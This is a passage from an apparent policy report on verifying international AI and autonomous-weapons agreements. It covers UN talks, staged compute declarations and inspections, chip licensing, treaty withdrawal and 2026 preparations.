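The text provides for very little checking by other states. It includes legal reviews, in which a government examines whether its own new weapon would comply with the law. Türkiye stated for the record that each state conducts these reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined national reviews, including reviews of significant modifications, with a voluntary exchange of practices. This addresses software updates, but leaves the weapon's owner to check them.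 The chair's summary of the final elements does not mention foreign inspections.

In November 2026, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. The members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the convention works by consensus, a single member can block an agreement.

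### Whether a rule is worth having without strong checks

Most governments in these talks expect each state to interpret the rules, apply them to its own weapons and publish some of its procedures. They are not trying to build the kind of verification Harack and colleagues describe. The convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either.

One argument for this approach is that much of its benefit does not depend on trust between the strongest powers. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police forces might use them and criminals or armed groups might obtain them. If most countries refused to build or export such weapons, fewer would reach these groups, even if one large army cheated. A clear rule also gives manufacturers' lawyers, defence ministry buyers and individual officers something to cite when they object.

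National weapon reviews, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires of the states that have joined it, can also have some effect. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* argues that states should share more information about how they conduct these reviews, because they take a lot of money and technical skill. Shared test methods would let smaller countries find dangerous flaws they would otherwise miss. They would also give other governments some idea of what a careful review looks like and which states are not doing one.

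Violations of some rules are easier to show from evidence after an incident than violations of others. The ICRC proposes to allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers would be off limits, because it may be back in civilian service the next day. If an autonomous munition hits a bus, the wreck is evidence of a violation, whereas a breach of a requirement for adequate human judgment leaves no such trace. Even with the bus, investigators would have to show that the munition was acting autonomously, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved. Logs would help establish this, even if the army opened them only to a domestic court.

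The first argument against such rules is that cheating brings the greatest advantage during a war. Suppose both sides have promised to keep an operator in control, and one starts losing most of its munitions to jamming. It can switch within days to software that doesn't need an operator, and the other side may find out only from its own losses. An army that expects this will prepare the same software in advance, and to outsiders it will look as if it intends to cheat.

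National reviews do not relieve that suspicion, because the government that wants the weapon also judges it and may keep the result secret. A review of this year's software is also of little use in judging next year's. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that the legal reviews in the UN text apply to each state only according to its own obligations. Austria warned that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. If every government may decide for itself what counts as human control, as Russia proposes, it would be hard to accuse any of them of a violation.

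A weakly verified rule can also do harm if governments rely on it too much. A government that cancelled its defences against autonomous attacks because a rival had signed an agreement would be taking a serious risk. The UN text does not encourage this, since it leaves every army free to prepare for such attacks.

The rules that seem worth adopting without strong checks are those where one army's secret violation would not decide a war. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is a good candidate, although armies that mostly fight infantry may disagree. A promise not to let software launch strategic weapons is a poor candidate if a state would have to stake its survival on the other side's honesty. Under either kind of rule, armies could start keeping tamper-evident logs for their own investigations and decide later what to show others.

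### Civilian devices

Harack and colleagues focused on weapons because secrecy is strictest there, and they say they probably missed methods that would suit civilian devices. Several of the same mechanisms look much easier to use in a delivery drone or a self-driving car. A manufacturer can let a regulator examine the design under a confidentiality agreement, because the worst likely result of a leak is lost business. The device can reject any update without a valid signature, and the regulator can keep the fingerprint of each approved version. After a crash, investigators can read the log within days instead of waiting years for the secrets to lose their value.

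Rules that a chip enforces are also more acceptable outside combat. A delivery drone that loses contact can land, as long as it does so safely. Hospitals and power companies would be less willing to accept automatic shutdowns, for much the same reason as armies.

Software updates remain a problem because the owner has the device and may want to modify it. Someone who attaches a grenade to a delivery drone and loads an open image-recognition model has made an autonomous weapon without any of the factories or stockpiles that inspectors would visit. A manufacturer can make this harder by locking the drone's software, but a buyer can still replace the whole computer, which in a small drone may be a single circuit board.

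## Bringing a regime into force and responding to breaches

Inspectors could check some of these rules now, but checking others would require equipment that nobody has built, so a treaty would have to introduce its rules in stages. It would also have to settle how long each check may take and what happens when a state fails one.

### An order for introducing the rules

The parties could start with declarations, which need no new technology. Each state would list its data centers and chips, and its developers would report their largest training runs. At the same time, the parties could introduce audits and whistleblower protections, two of the four means of verification that the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists. Harack and colleagues add that declarations make cheating easier to prove. A verifier who finds an undeclared building full of chips doesn't have to show what the chips were doing,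 because failing to declare them is already a violation.

Declarations are weak evidence on their own. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who study zero-knowledge proofs of training, point out that today's compute thresholds rely on self-reporting because there is no technical method for verifying a training run. Random visits and staff interviews would only partly make up for this.

Some governments would also refuse to give a rival their full list of sites on the first day. Harack and colleagues suggest cryptographic escrow, which Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed for treaty declarations in 2019. The state hands over a separate cryptographic commitment for each site and reveals the entries gradually. Suppose it commits to 40 sites and lies about four of them, and each month the Verifier picks two entries at random to open and inspect. The chance of finding a false entry is 49% after three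 months and 98% after a year. The state keeps much of its list secret for months, but a false entry can go undetected for just as long. The parties could open entries faster as they became less worried about the consequences.

The next step would be to record and check the work done at a few large data centers. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could make a few key sites verifiable, to a politically workable standard, in about a year. More robust systems covering more compute would probably take one to three years of intense effort.

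| Stage | Possible start | What inspectors check | Rules it might support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | At once | Lists of sites and chips | A duty to declare the largest training runs |
| Key sites | After about a year | Recorded work at a few large data centers | Limits on training at those sites |
| Wider coverage | After one to three years | Smaller sites and older chips too | Caps on fine-tuning, and approved models for inference |
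| Mobile equipment | Unknown | Military containers and records of weapon use | Limits on what containers run, and human approval of attacks |

The timing of the two middle stages comes from Harack and colleagues, but the match between stages and rules is only a rough suggestion. They base their estimates on the main technologies already existing. Some leading chips have confidential computing, and engineers might build recording devices for network cables within months. Most of the remaining work is the large political and logistical effort of installing the equipment in cooperation with a rival.

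One year still looks optimistic. Both of Harack and colleagues' technical approaches need a neutral data center, and they say it is not yet fully clear that anyone can build one secure enough. They also note that engineers worked on nuclear verification at significant scale for many years before states used the results in agreements such as the INF Treaty. A crash program might produce checks good enough for commercial computing within a year, but an intelligence agency would probably want much longer before trusting the equipment with its own work.

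For that reason, Harack and colleagues suggest letting each state exempt a few sites or workloads at first and reducing the number over time. In the hypothetical country with a million chips, a 5% exemption would cover 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed for training runs, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six days. The parties could reduce that danger by requiring slow links between groups of exempt chips.

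The treaty could also forbid practices that obstruct verification. The START treaty on nuclear weapons required each side to broadcast data from its missile test flights unencrypted, so that the other could read it. For AI, Harack and colleagues suggest limiting the number and complexity of declarations, because a state could otherwise submit more than the inspectors could process.

### What a pause would require before the tools are ready

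If two governments agreed to stop all training of new models before they had installed verification equipment, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a chip was training a model or running one for customers. They could much more easily confirm that a machine was off, by sealing its power supply and reading the meter. An early and strict pause might therefore mean switching off most of the chips it covered. Verification equipment would then allow the owners to switch them back on.

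Leaving chips idle would be very expensive. At $30,000 a chip and a working life of five years, a million idle chips would lose about $500 million in value each month, and their owners would also lose the income from them. Harack and colleagues mention verifiably powering down chips as a theoretical option, but they don't pursue it because it would significantly damage a state's AI industry.

With suitable tools, owners could bring the chips back into use in stages. Slow links would let them serve customers again, and checks of training transcripts could later permit training below the limit. Companies that opposed the pause would have a strong reason to fund this research, since each new tool would let them use more of their hardware.

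The argument is weaker if human inspectors can do most of the verification, as AI Frontiers claims. A pause could then leave commercial services running from the start. But a site that refused to admit inspectors, such as a military data center, would still have to shut down or remain outside the pause. Under a treaty that only required states to declare large runs, they would have no reason to switch anything off.

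### How much delay each layer can bear

A check that comes too late may find only the finished model. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. In 30 days they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

If an intelligence agency took three weeks to become suspicious and diplomats took nine days to arrange a visit, inspectors would arrive as a run of that size was ending. The time available to detect and inspect an activity depends heavily on what the activity is.

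| Activity | Time the hidden chips need | Delay that still allows inspectors to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | A few months |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | A day or two |
| Later training of 10²³ FLOP | 7 hours | A few hours |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a thousand books | 10 seconds | None |
| Running 1,000 copies of a trillion-weight model | None | None |

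Late checks on small fine-tuning jobs and inference can't prevent violations, but they can still deter them if the penalties are severe enough. Weapons inspections are also likely to come too late, since ten technicians could convert the 10,000 munitions in the earlier example within four days. Checking the sealed records of attacks can wait for years because their purpose is to establish who was responsible.

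For declared chips, the parties have more room to bargain. Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps, in order: the Prover applies a rule, the Prover commits to a record, the Verifier checks the record, and any penalty follows. The Prover should commit almost immediately, because it can rewrite the record until it does. The check can wait until the Prover's secrets have lost some of their value, but the Verifier will want it soon because the Prover could be cheating in the meantime.

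Each state would have to accept the same delay it demanded of its rival. Harack and colleagues add that both may come to prefer fast checks, since frequent exchanges can make cooperation more stable. A state has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to discover it within a week rather than a year. The treaty could set different delays for different secrets, perhaps a day for chip counts, a month for commercial training and a year for military inference, and shorten them as the regime matured. For the largest training runs, two-key encryption could keep the new model locked until the check was complete.

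Long delays make record-keeping more important. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the Prover stores the evidence itself. The treaty would have to count a missing file as a failed check, because otherwise a dishonest state could hide a breach by deleting the files that show it.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, Moscow offered three nuclear test inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The dispute shows how governments decide how much doubt they will accept. Disagreements over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty were also obstacles, as Daley notes in War on the Rocks.

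In an invented example, seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret nuclear tests. Inspecting three tremors chosen at random would give a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 31% chance. A seismologist could calculate these figures, but which was high enough depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much the inspectors might learn about other things while they were there.

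An AI treaty would require the same kind of political judgment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the goal that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Whether 10,000 hidden chips are too few to matter depends on the treaty's compute limit. They would need most of a year to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a few days to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

Extra certainty takes much more work for some questions than for others. If the Verifier is sampling a complete set of records, raising the chance of finding a violation from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more checks. Searching for chips that are missing from the records is much harder and may require access to a country's most secret sites. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The INF Treaty achieved fairly high certainty, but only after years of detailed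 negotiation and by concentrating on a narrow class of missiles.

### From an alarm to a breach

Even a good test will sometimes wrongly flag an honest state. In the earlier example, finding a small fine-tuning run took about 380,000 checks a year. If the test wrongly failed one honest record in a thousand, it would produce about 380 false alarms a year, more than one a day. The treaty could not survive if each one led to a public accusation.

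The parties could repeat a failed check at a second neutral data center in a different country. Harack and colleagues suggest having several such centers so that important cases can be checked independently. If the two centers' errors were unrelated, both would wrongly fail the same honest record only one time in a million, and false alarms would drop to about one every two and a half years. In practice some errors would be shared, because a company's unusual software might cause errors at both centers. Human assessors could then review the few cases that failed both checks.

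A suspected hidden site requires a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a particular place at the Verifier's request. Such inspections also help with what Harack and colleagues call the disclosure dilemma. A government that learns of a secret data center from an informant may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the informant. If the treaty lets the government name a site without giving reasons, it can send inspectors and keep its source secret.

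The same right would let a government ask to see a missile factory by claiming to be looking for AI chips. An annual quota would limit such abuse, but negotiators would have to agree on a number, something they failed to do in 1963. Managed access, under which the host may restrict where inspectors go or cover unrelated equipment, would also help. Nuclear inspectors have also measured objects from the outside when the host would not let them look inside.

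Notice has to be short, because the owner might be able to remove the hidden cluster without leaving traces if given a couple of weeks. Doing so overnight would probably be hard, since the cluster would fill about 140 racks of 72 chips each.

The parties in Daley's reference case agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They might treat a late chip report as an error to correct, but if a state refuses a challenge inspection, they might allow the other side to stop opening its own records. A hidden cluster on the scale of the example would be much more serious. Agreed consequences would make it harder for a government to ignore a violation because responding was inconvenient, or to use a clerical mistake as an excuse to leave the regime. A response would still require a political decision, since no secretariat can make a powerful state impose sanctions.

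### Who holds the keys to licensed chips

Some penalties could be built into the hardware, because whoever issues the digital licences described earlier could refuse to renew them after a breach. Harack and colleagues describe three arrangements, which differ most in what happens when a state leaves the treaty.

| Who issues the licences | Effect on a state that leaves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
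| That state, while its rival watches | Its chips keep working | Leaving costs little |
| Its rival | Its chips may stop | The rival can stop them for unrelated reasons |
| Several parties jointly | Its chips may stop | Key holders may block or delay licences |

If two states licensed each other's chips, each could damage the other's AI industry. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, where mutual vulnerability discourages both sides from attacking. This is only partly reassuring, because a state that feared a cutoff might secretly build unlicensed chips as insurance.

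Joint licensing could spread the power more widely. Cryptographers can split authority among several key holders so that none can issue a licence alone. If there were five holders and all had to agree, any of them could veto a licence, and destroying one key would prevent all future licences. If any three were enough, neither superpower could block a licence alone, but three neutral countries could issue one even if both superpowers objected. If four had to agree, a superpower would need only one ally to block a licence.

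The length of a licence also matters, because a state that left the treaty could keep using its chips until its licences expired, for example for up to 30 days. A million chips could in principle perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, so each licence would need to specify an approved task as well as an expiry date. Very short licences would make leaving harder, but a technical failure at the licensing office could then shut down all software that relies on the chips, including hospitals' software.

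A determined state would also try to remove the locks. Harack and colleagues expect that simple locks on a rack of chips might be easy to bypass, while locks built into the chips could be extremely difficult to bypass, depending on their design. New built-in locks could only be added to new chips, so this kind of penalty would be weak in the first years of a treaty.

### What a state could seize on leaving

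A state that leaves the regime keeps control of whatever is on its territory. Harack and colleagues compare a foreign-controlled facility to an embassy, which its own guards protect but the host country could take by force. The host could then seize any inspection equipment, foreign computers and secret tests in the building. This is the reason for letting each side erase or destroy the computers in a neutral data center if someone attacks it.

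The parties could make leaving less attractive by moving some of their own chips to neutral countries. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this gradually and at the same pace, so that neither party is exposed first. If the hypothetical country moved 200,000 of its million chips abroad, it would lose them by leaving, but the 800,000 at home could still repeat the example's training run in under four days if it could link them all together. The prospect of losing chips would therefore discourage a state from leaving, but the loss would do little to contain a state that left anyway. Moving most of the chips abroad would contain such a state better, but few governments would accept that much dependence on a foreign host.

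A notice period would help only if inspections continued during it. With three months' notice, the other side could watch for preparations for a large run and begin preparing its own. But a state planning to cheat would not give notice, so the treaty would also need rules for what happens if the records stop arriving.

### Preparations in 2026

Public preparations for such a regime are still small. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) reports that the May workshop included about a hundred researchers and engineers, as well as funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, initiated a meeting on treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits spent several days there identifying problems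 and planning how to prepare verification methods.

In the United States, members of Congress introduced two bills in the summer of 2026 that would give the government some of the information it would need for a treaty declaration. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about certain models that a company uses only internally, including those able to speed up AI research substantially. Other countries would still need their own way to check what the US government declared.

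The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a wider program in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Their seven areas include speeding up the development of verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, and diplomacy that keeps international cooperation possible. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation now. They also fear that, without preparation, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

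Their program also aims to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also make China suspect that verification was another way to hold it back.

Harack and colleagues recommend several steps that would be useful under many treaties. Governments could begin tracking chips and keep the results to themselves for now. They could offer rewards to people who find flaws in proposed verification systems, and explicitly permit their scientists to discuss the subject with foreign colleagues. They could also stop building AI data centers next to weapons plants and other secret sites. An inspector would learn almost nothing sensitive from seeing racks of AI chips, but might learn a great deal from a missile workshop next door. Separating the two is much cheaper before construction than after.

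The case against preparing is that a government may use the tools for purposes their designers did not intend. Chip licences could help enforce a treaty, but they could also let a government punish a company it disliked or favour a few large firms. Once the system existed, a future government could impose such controls quickly. One of the five tests Fist and colleagues set for any policy is that it should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

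The objection is much stronger for some tools than for others. Keeping data centers away from weapons plants gives nobody power over what the chips compute, and engineers could learn a lot from a prototype network recorder that experts try to break before any government required one. A chip register is more open to abuse, since a government could use it to decide whom to tax, search or cut off. Remote locks are the riskiest because they can be used for control from the day they are installed. Governments could reasonably fund research on locks but leave them out of chips on sale until a treaty settled who would hold the keys, though this would delay the start of licensing by years.
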